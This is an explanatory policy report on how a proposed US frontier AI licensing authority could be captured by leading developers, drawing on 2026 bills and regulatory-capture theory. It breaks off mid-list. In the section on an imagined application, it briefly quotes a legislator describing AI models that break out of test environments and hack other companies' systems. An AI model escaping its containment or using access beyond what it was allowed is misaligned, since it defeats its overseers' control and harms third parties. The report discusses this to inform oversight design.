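# Capture of a Frontier AI Licensing Authority by Leading Developers

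## What a licence for frontier AI would control

A licensing authority for frontier AI would be a public body that decides who may train, use or release the most capable AI models. Governments already license banks, medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors in broadly this way. The United States has no such body for AI, although legislators, researchers and some AI developers have proposed versions of one since 2023. Opponents, and some supporters, worry that the authority would come to serve the few firms it licensed, which economists and political scientists call regulatory capture. This worry is a prediction based mostly on what happened in other industries. The risk depends largely on what the licence would cover and who would make each decision.

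A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its day. Because that standard keeps moving, the drafters of laws have instead used the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The bill's heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Few firms meet both criteria. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, follows Reuters in naming Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models.

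A licence is a permission that a developer must obtain from a public authority before it trains such a model, uses it internally or releases it. People often use the word for several arrangements, some of which involve no permission.

### Registration, licensing, approval and permission to train

Registration is the lightest form of control. A developer tells the government who it is and what it is building, and the government cannot refuse to register it. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public list of them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, highlights that these developers would also have to disclose who ultimately owns them.

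A developer licence applies to the firm, as a bank's charter does. The clearest American example is Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. A charter settles whether an organisation is fit to be in the business but not whether any particular model is safe, so Jayapal would also require federal approval of high-risk systems before release.

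Approval before release applies to the model, much as a drug regulator's approval applies to the drug, and the developer cannot release the model until an official signs. If the government has only a power to block, the developer can release the model unless an official acts in time. In September 2026 three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe and let the company contest the decision in federal court. An authority that wanted to favour a developer could do so under a blocking power by doing nothing, which leaves little for critics to examine, whereas under an approval requirement it would have to put its name to a finding. However, an approval requirement also lets officials hurt a newcomer simply by leaving its application undecided.

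A licence could control a model before release by requiring permission to train it or to use it inside the company. A developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor, and a model can do damage during testing. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". An authority that reviewed models only when they were ready for release would be too late to prevent this. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 that companies carry out mandatory risk assessments before they train or internally deploy advanced models, and meet safety thresholds before advancing them further. If a public authority judged whether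 a company had met those thresholds, its approval would amount to a licence to continue.

The FRONTIER Act would require registration but none of the other three permissions. The only licences in the bill go to private evaluators. The bill would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike a licence refusal, which stands until someone changes it, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

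### An imagined application

Suppose Congress has created an authority with the power to approve models before release, and a developer has just finished training one. No single bill contains the whole procedure that follows, but most of its parts appear in at least one.

The first step is to determine whether a model needs a licence, by comparing the number of operations used to train it with a threshold. The developer counts the operations, since it holds the training records, and officials or legislators set the threshold. Proposed thresholds differ. The House version of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, and lets a new secretary adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could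 raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so if better methods made dangerous models possible with less computing, only Congress could bring them under the law. The Under Secretary would also write the criteria for whether a modified model counts as substantially new, and a generous reading of them could let a developer release many upgrades without a new review.

The applicant then files its evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main document is a "frontier AI framework", a published set of protocols for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the framework's risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. The framework must also describe how it incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practice, so the leading developers' existing practices would become part of the standard. The developer also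 decides what to redact from its public reports as a trade secret or a security matter, and an official must decide how much justification to demand.

The next step is testing, in which evaluators try to get the model to help with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. If the model produces nothing dangerous, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly. The result therefore depends on the evaluators' skill and patience, and on how much access the developer gives them. Stan reports that the Senate fight was over who should run the tests, and that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Jayapal would give the job to isolated government facilities. The FRONTIER Act would leave the continuing assessment of the largest developers to government-licensed private evaluators.

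Once the results are in, someone must decide whether the model passes. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark is whether a developer has reduced risk enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. This is a comparison of expected values, so small disagreements about probability can outweigh everything else. Suppose a model would bring the public $1 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. No accident record exists to show which estimate is right, so an official who preferred the lower one, whatever the reason, would be hard to prove wrong.

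The authority could grant a licence with conditions. It could limit who may use the model, order continuous monitoring, or require prompt reports of incidents, for which the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Someone must then judge whether the developer is keeping to the conditions and whether a breach is worth punishing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting duties. State attorneys general who opted in could do the same, which would matter if the Attorney General had lost interest in enforcement.

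A disappointed applicant can appeal. A developer under one of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could ask for a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Anthropic's own draft bill would involve a court earlier, because the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a court to do it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both arrangements protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials. Neither summary describes a similar hearing for people who think officials let a dangerous model through, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) American courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Officials who expect a lawsuit from only one side have some reason to favour that side, even if nobody has lobbied them.

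### Proposals since 2023

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached a wide American audience on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate judiciary subcommittee. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and for an agency that could recall products afterwards. He also warned that burdensome rules might do little except keep small companies out. Both men supported versions of the same institution, but Altman's licence would apply earlier than Marcus's review, at development rather than just before deployment.

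Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) developed the idea in more detail. It proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to secure compliance, of which licensing was the strongest. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper itself listed regulatory capture and the centralisation of power among the dangers of its approach. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff.

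The same two senators asked for less in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The bill defers licensing to a later plan, which, according to the text on congress.wiki, would recommend "licensing requirements", among other things. The political climate had also changed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023 with a federal government that has since fought state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

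A series of AI security incidents revived the subject in 2026, and the new proposals differ mainly in who would make the decisions. Some would use an existing department. A draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Senator Mark Warner would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the same department, lead the testing and verification of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan would add private evaluators. Another plan would give the work to a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

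Sanders and Casar want a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bills would pause advanced AI development until the department was staffed and had safety rules in place, and would ban superintelligence, which the House bill defines partly as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. This is the most far-reaching control proposed, because a company could not even train or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. It would also rely unusually heavily on a single new institution.

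### The position in early December 2026

Congress has enacted none of this. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 10 September, Gold (2026) expected the Senate talks to produce a bill as early as the following week, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In November, Cruz spoke of common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

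Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. The original bill would have barred new state obligations on the subjects it covers, but her revision of 19 November would let states keep laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The reported additions cover incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, but do not include a licence to train or release models. Jacobs and her colleagues have published only an outline of their bill, which would combine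 safety frameworks and civil penalties with a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models.

All of these bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January. Democrats will then hold both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs there, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard.

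Existing law comes mostly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have frontier-safety statutes that cover matters such as published safety frameworks and incident reports, but do not require a licence to release a model. At the federal level, developers work on pre-deployment evaluations with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists this partnership among the building blocks of a future system.

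The administration's reported practice also seems inconsistent with the executive order. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI was arguing for a statute at the time and may have overstated how often this happens. If its description is even roughly right, officials are already deciding which models reach the public without a published threshold or standard of evidence, and without a settled route of appeal.

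## What counts as regulatory capture

Officials who hold back AI models without published criteria may be acting arbitrarily, but that alone would not make them captured. People allege capture far more often than they prove it. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators on the left and right blamed captured agencies, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) noted in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that these claims commonly lacked solid evidence. A Brookings review of the book, *What is regulatory capture?*, calls capture a "rather undisciplined political idea". Without a stricter definition, granting a licence to a leading developer would look like capture.

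### Bernstein's life cycle and Dal Bó's review

Political scientist Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) set out an influential early version of the idea, describing a regulatory commission's life cycle in four stages. During gestation, public anger about an abuse builds until the legislature creates the commission. In its youth, the commission is aggressive but inexperienced, and the firms it faces are well organised. By maturity, the public has lost interest, so the commission deals mainly with the industry and learns to avoid conflict with it. In old age, it mainly protects the position of the established firms.

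Bernstein drew on a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised him against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He thought the commission that enforced it would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and come to share the railroads' view as it got older, so the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture, contains only a prediction by an observer who may have had a stake in the matter. Showing capture would require examining the commission's later decisions.

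Under the life-cycle theory, agencies become captured as they age, so a new AI authority could expect some years of independence. Weingast (1978) tested this theory against a model in which politicians serve whichever groups reward them at elections. In his model, producers dominate an agency once the wider public stops voting on the issue, and a captured agency can recover if voters take it up again. On that view, voters' continuing interest in the security incidents of 2026 would protect an authority founded after them more than its youth would.

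The economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the later research, much of it on utilities, and writers have taken a broad and a narrow definition of capture from his work. The broad one, which Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*, covers special interests' influence on any kind of state intervention. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* adopts the narrow one, which covers regulated firms' manipulation of the authorities that supervise them. The first definition is too broad for judging a licensing authority because it would include a successful campaign for a good law.

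*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) also sets out a model with a legislature, an agency and a firm. In the standard version, the legislature cannot see the firm's true costs, but the agency sometimes can. If the agency reports that costs are low, the legislature cuts the firm's prices. The firm would therefore pay the agency to keep quiet, up to the amount it would lose from the report. The legislature can respond by rewarding honest reports, or by narrowing the agency's discretion so that its silence is worth less to the firm. An AI licensing authority would be in a similar position, but it would report on the danger of an AI model instead of a firm's costs. Dal Bó's model explains how capture could happen but not how often it does, and *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter) notes that Dal Bó himself called the empirical evidence scarce.

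### A three-part test

In Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen in the statute or in the way officials apply it. Anyone who alleges capture ought to show:

- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that critics could challenge and show to be wrong;
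- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, intended to produce the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law, and the Under Secretary then raised the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^27, as the leading developers had asked. Critics who called this capture would need a standard, such as the bill's own weighing of benefits against catastrophic risk. They would have to show that the higher threshold let through models that failed this standard. If models below 10^27 operations had proved harmless, the change would only have reduced paperwork. The critics would also have to show that the developers' efforts helped to cause the change, since the Under Secretary might have raised the threshold because there weren't enough staff to review so many models.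 Even then, they would have shown only one bad decision, and the definition requires a pattern.

Choosing a standard is difficult. Carpenter and Moss mention two, what democratic majorities repeatedly support and what welfare economics would recommend, but do not decide between them. They ask only that critics state a standard and defend it. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for an agency that neglects the law but badly if the industry shaped the law, because an authority could then follow the statute faithfully and still serve the developers who drafted it.

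Showing that an industry gained from a rule does little to prove capture. Almost every regulation benefits someone, so a search for winners is, as the economist Roger Noll warned, "virtually certain to succeed". In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton dust standard once they complied with it, and presumed that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American rule, or broad public support could also explain why the standard survived.

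The American case that Carpenter and Moss consider closest to proven capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it. In 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told the Senate that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the people they were supposed to regulate. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss consider the airlines' own actions and intent hard to prove.

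The intent requirement is the most debatable part of the test. At one point Carpenter and Moss say that firms must knowingly push regulation away from the public interest, which would excuse any developer whose executives sincerely thought their preferred rule was best for everyone. The test itself requires only that the industry intended the policy shift. That reading is easier to apply, because an investigator can usually find out what a company asked for but not what its executives believed. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may mean missing real cases, but they think false alarms are currently the more common mistake. Cultural capture, in which regulators come to see problems as the industry does, counts under their test only if firms deliberately worked to shape that outlook.

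### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture is weak if it makes regulation less useful but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. It is strong if the public would do better with no regulation, or with a completely new system. Moss and Carpenter express the difference as an inequality, where B is the benefits of a regulation, K its ordinary costs, and C the loss that capture causes. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least some minimum, η. Capture is strong when C is greater than B − K − η, and weak when C is smaller. Suppose a licensing system would bring $10 billion a year in benefits at a cost of $4 billion, and η is zero. Capture would be strong if it destroyed more than $6 billion of value a year.

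Strong capture is therefore different from pervasive capture. The public could still benefit on balance from a very valuable regulator even if industry influenced nearly all of its decisions, while a little influence could cancel the benefit of a rule that was barely worth having. With frontier AI, much of B would come from preventing disasters, so people who disagree about the risk of disaster will also disagree about how much capture to tolerate.

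The distinction matters because writers often treat capture by itself as an argument against regulation. Dickinson counts capture among his reasons for leaving AI to general law, such as tort and contract law. Moss and Carpenter think that only strong capture, which they suspect is rare, justifies abolishing a system of regulation. However, Dickinson is asking whether to create new rules, and an authority that does not exist has no record from which to estimate C.

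Bernstein and his contemporaries worried mainly about captured agencies that protected established firms from newcomers. Corrosive capture instead weakens or blocks regulation so that firms spend less on compliance. Posner thinks the word "capture" is no longer useful because firms now mostly want to weaken regulation rather than control it, while Moss and Carpenter keep the word and widen its definition. Under corrosive capture, an agency may enforce rules weakly, or a federal agency may stop states from acting. Two federal banking regulators stopped states in the 1990s and early 2000s by ruling that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised.

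If corrosive capture is strong, abolishing the regulation would give the firms what they wanted, so the better remedy may be a new regulator. The US Interior Department replaced its Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. An AI licensing authority could suffer from both kinds of capture at once, by being lenient with the leading developers while imposing excessive paperwork on new applicants.

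### Hard cases

Lawful lobbying may or may not lead to capture. No capture has occurred if a developer lobbies an official openly and the official adopts a better rule as a result, but the same lobbying may have been the means of capture if the official repeatedly adopts worse rules. Reiss (2014) objects that the word "capture" stigmatises close ties between industry and regulator from the start and so hides their benefits. The three-part test avoids most of this problem because it does not treat closeness as evidence of harm.

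A rule that the industry wants may also serve the public. In 1927, every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to expand the broadcast spectrum as a way to keep costs down and protect the quality of existing broadcasts. Later writers commonly attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this. Similarly, support from leading developers does not count against mandatory testing of AI models. It is more useful to compare a rule with the one officials would have adopted without the developers' efforts. If a developer obtained an exemption from a testing law for its most dangerous product, that could be weak capture even if the law was still worth passing.

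A lenient decision may come from ignorance. Suppose the authority approves a model that someone later uses to attack a hospital's computers. If nobody could have found the danger with the methods available at the time, the officials made an honest error. If the developer knew about the danger and left it out of the application, the officials are equally innocent, but repeated omissions of this kind would be information capture. If the authority missed the danger because it had two evaluators for thirty models, the blame lies with whoever set its budget, unless the developers had lobbied to keep the budget small.

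In Nolan McCarty's work on complex policy, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, officials who must get specialised information from firms may make decisions that favour those firms even while pursuing the public interest. The public may still do better under this arrangement than under a ban or no regulation at all.

An authority might also favour one developer over another. The definition covers this, since one part of an industry can distort regulation to the disadvantage of the rest. But the authority may have good reasons. One developer may have better evidence of safety, or officials may have already reviewed a dozen of its models and have less to learn about the next. Research by Carpenter showed that large firms can gain an advantage from regulation without any capture. A rival that complained would have to show that its applications were treated worse on similar evidence, and that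 the favoured developer had helped cause this.

Politicians can also sway an agency for their own reasons. According to Christopher Carrigan, some of the pro-industry pressure on the Minerals Management Service came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the federal mine safety agency affected its actions beyond the industry's influence. ARI described a White House practice of holding back models on unspecified criteria, which looks like political control on present evidence. It would begin to look like capture if a developer had arranged such delays to hold up its competitors.

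Groups outside the regulated industry can also distort regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, and that these groups might try to influence a central AI regulator. Carpenter and Moss would allow the term "capture" to cover such groups, although their definition focuses on the regulated industry.

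### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

There are no licensing decisions to test, so the nearest evidence concerns companies' efforts to influence AI policy in general. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition is broader than Carpenter and Moss's because it does not require intent.

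Wei and colleagues showed the interviewees a list of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The paper gives these counts:

| Channel of influence | Interviews | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting regulation as a threat to innovation or to competition with China; promoting companies' own safety policies as the model for rules |
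| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings; lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories; supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data; publicising favourable examples |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Dismissing experts from outside the industry; officials' wish to be close to admired executives |
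| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money; prestigious speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delays to the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Large numbers of industry comments on a federal risk framework |

The interviewees disagreed about whether the revolving door was already a serious problem, though several expected it to grow once regulation began.

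Most of them feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none, for example by exempting particular companies or moving duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses using them. Some worried that regulation would overemphasise certain goals, or that officials would fail to enforce it. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run cost billions of dollars. The other said that AI companies were not trying to build such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold suggests that this second argument has since weakened.

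These results are a useful guide to what informed outsiders worried about, but they cannot show how common capture is. Wei and colleagues selected people for their expertise, partly through personal referrals, and contacted nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewees saw a list of channels, so the counts partly reflect which items they recognised. The counts also don't measure how well each channel works, so agenda-setting, with 15 mentions, is not necessarily more effective than donations, with four. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no common standard for judging whether policy had gone wrong. Most did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues decline to predict what will happen once regulation matures.

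### Evidence from public comments

Companies might also try to overwhelm regulators with technical material in their public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It uses language models to extract the sources each comment cites, then compares different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

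Businesses cited less in their comments than most other groups. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, which was not reliably different from other groups. Just 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made 55% of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

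However, a count of citations can miss the information that gives a developer its advantage. A company can show an official an unpublished test result in a private meeting, and that result may matter more than 50 references. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the comments changed policy, since many of the proposals had not yet led to regulation. Even an agency's reply to a comment is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

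## Why leading developers might want a licence

Companies usually complain about regulation, but they might ask for a licence if it kept out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation, which officials then run mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can pay established firms subsidies, fix their prices, suppress substitutes for their products and keep out newcomers. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. Even regulation with a safety purpose could restrict it. According to Stigler, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60%, through its power to decide which ones to insure.

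The public might put up with this because each person loses so little. Suppose a licensing rule lets four developers charge their 100 million customers a total of $1 billion more a year for AI services. Each customer loses $10, which is worth less than the time it would take to read the rule. Each developer gains $250 million and can afford to lobby all year. The four developers can also check that each is paying its share of the campaign, which 100 million customers could not do. However, many of the leading developers' customers are banks and software companies, which spend enough on AI to organise too.

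### Airlines and the limits of protection

One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938. A company that wanted to fly a scheduled interstate route had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required it, and the airlines already on the route could argue that it didn't. In 1971 Stigler observed that the Board had never admitted a new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier). Stephen Breyer, who had worked on a Senate inquiry into the Board, reported in *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982) that it received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic industry between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. The Board had certified some smaller local airlines in the 1940s, but mostly kept them off the trunk routes. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which the Board didn't regulate because it flew only within California, charged about half as much as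 the regulated airlines over similar distances.

An AI licensing authority would probably have less power to exclude newcomers than the Board had. The Board left safety to another agency and could refuse a new airline because the market already had enough. An authority that judged only whether a model was safe could not refuse a developer for that reason. It could still keep newcomers out through expensive applications, slow decisions or standards that only the leading developers could meet.

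Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, explained why regulators rarely give an industry everything it wants. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), a regulator sets a price to maximise political support, which falls as the price rises, because customers vote, and rises with the industry's profit, because the industry rewards regulators who help it. Near the price a monopolist would choose, a small price cut costs the industry very little. Suppose a monopolist with no running costs sells 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Its profit peaks at $2,500 when the price is $50. Cutting the price to $45 saves customers 10% on each unit but lowers profit by only 1%, to $2,475. The regulator gains support by making that cut, so the regulated price ends up below the monopoly price.

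On Peltzman's theory, an AI authority would give the leading developers some protection but also impose some burdens on them, and a disaster that angered voters would shift the balance towards burdens. Congress ended the airlines' protection in 1978, although most of the major airlines wanted to keep it. Peltzman also expected less demand for regulation in industries with a few large firms than in monopolies or highly competitive industries. Prices in industries with a few large firms already lie between the competitive and monopoly levels, so producers and consumers each have less to gain from changing them. Frontier AI has only a few large firms, so his theory gives less reason than Stigler's to expect the leading developers to seek protection.

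### A hypothetical application cost

Suppose a licence application costs $50 million in staff, testing and legal fees, and delays release by 60 days. These figures are invented, but the finances of the two companies in this example are roughly realistic. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, and that the software start-up Lovable had raised $400 million in one funding round. Suppose, then, that the leading developer has Anthropic's revenue and a new model that would raise it by 10%, while the entrant has $400 million, no revenue, and expenses of $20 million a month.

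| | Leading developer | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Application cost | $50 million, or 0.08% of annual revenue | $50 million, or 12.5% of funding |
| 60-day delay | About $1.1 billion in lost sales, or 1.6% of annual revenue | $40 million in expenses, or 10% of funding |
| Total | 1.7% of annual revenue | 22.5% of funding |

The leading developer loses more money, mostly from the delay, but the application cost barely affects it. The entrant loses more than a fifth of its funding before it can sell anything. A leading developer that wanted to keep out rivals would therefore prefer expensive paperwork to a long queue, unless the queue was longer for everyone else.

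An entrant with $400 million probably could not train a frontier model, since a single training run costs billions of dollars, according to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees. If the entrant instead had $10 billion and spent $500 million a month, the application would cost only 0.5% of its funding, but the delay would still use up 10%. Delay would therefore harm a well-funded challenger much more than the cost of applying.

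### Exemptions and open-weight models

A size threshold can reverse this result. If the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the entrant pays nothing and can release its model immediately, while the leading developer still has to pay and wait.

Some existing laws and proposals use that figure. Anthropic supported the $500 million exemption in California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, and says it proposed an early version. The exemption is partial, because smaller developers of frontier models must still publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. In June 2026, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft with the same revenue figure. The draft would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix,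 2026). Covered companies would have to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 60-day violation could cost $60 million, which is 15% of the imagined entrant's funding but less than 0.1% of the leading developer's revenue. Without the exemption, the entrant would have far more to fear from such a penalty than the leading developer would.

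Exempting small companies also creates problems. A company whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would face a $50 million cost, about a tenth of its revenue. An exempt company might also build a dangerous model. Legislators could instead exempt less capable models, whoever made them, but then a challenger would lose its exemption just as it caught up with the leaders.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit badly into either arrangement. Their developers may earn little from them, so a revenue threshold could exempt a model as capable as the leaders' own. Without an exemption, some licence conditions would be impossible to meet. A developer can monitor customers who use a model on the developer's servers, and can switch the model off if the authority suspends the licence, but it can do neither with copies on other people's computers. A rule that required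 continuous monitoring would in effect ban open-weight releases. That would help developers who sell access to closed models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, even if the drafters were thinking only of safety.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's charge

The most prominent recent argument over these motives began in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei argued that AI capabilities were advancing faster than developers could make the models safe. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider international agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Amodei's approach to China combined the offer of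 a deal, chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

In November he turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details of his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training new frontier models or using them internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
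- The government or licensed third parties would test models and audit developers, and officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

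Together, these powers would amount to a licensing system for the leading developers. The waiting period would restrict research rather than sales, so it would not cause the lost revenue in the hypothetical application.

David Sacks replied to the first essay in a post on X on 13 September. Sacks had served until March as the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and now heads the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. His argument, which Townhall (2026) quotes at length, runs roughly as follows:

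1. Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, and claim that their lead is growing.
2. They can therefore slow the frontier themselves, without anyone's permission.
3. They already have commercial reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable models.
4. They nevertheless want relief from antitrust law, an approval process that replaces product liability, and evaluators to police competitors behind the frontier.
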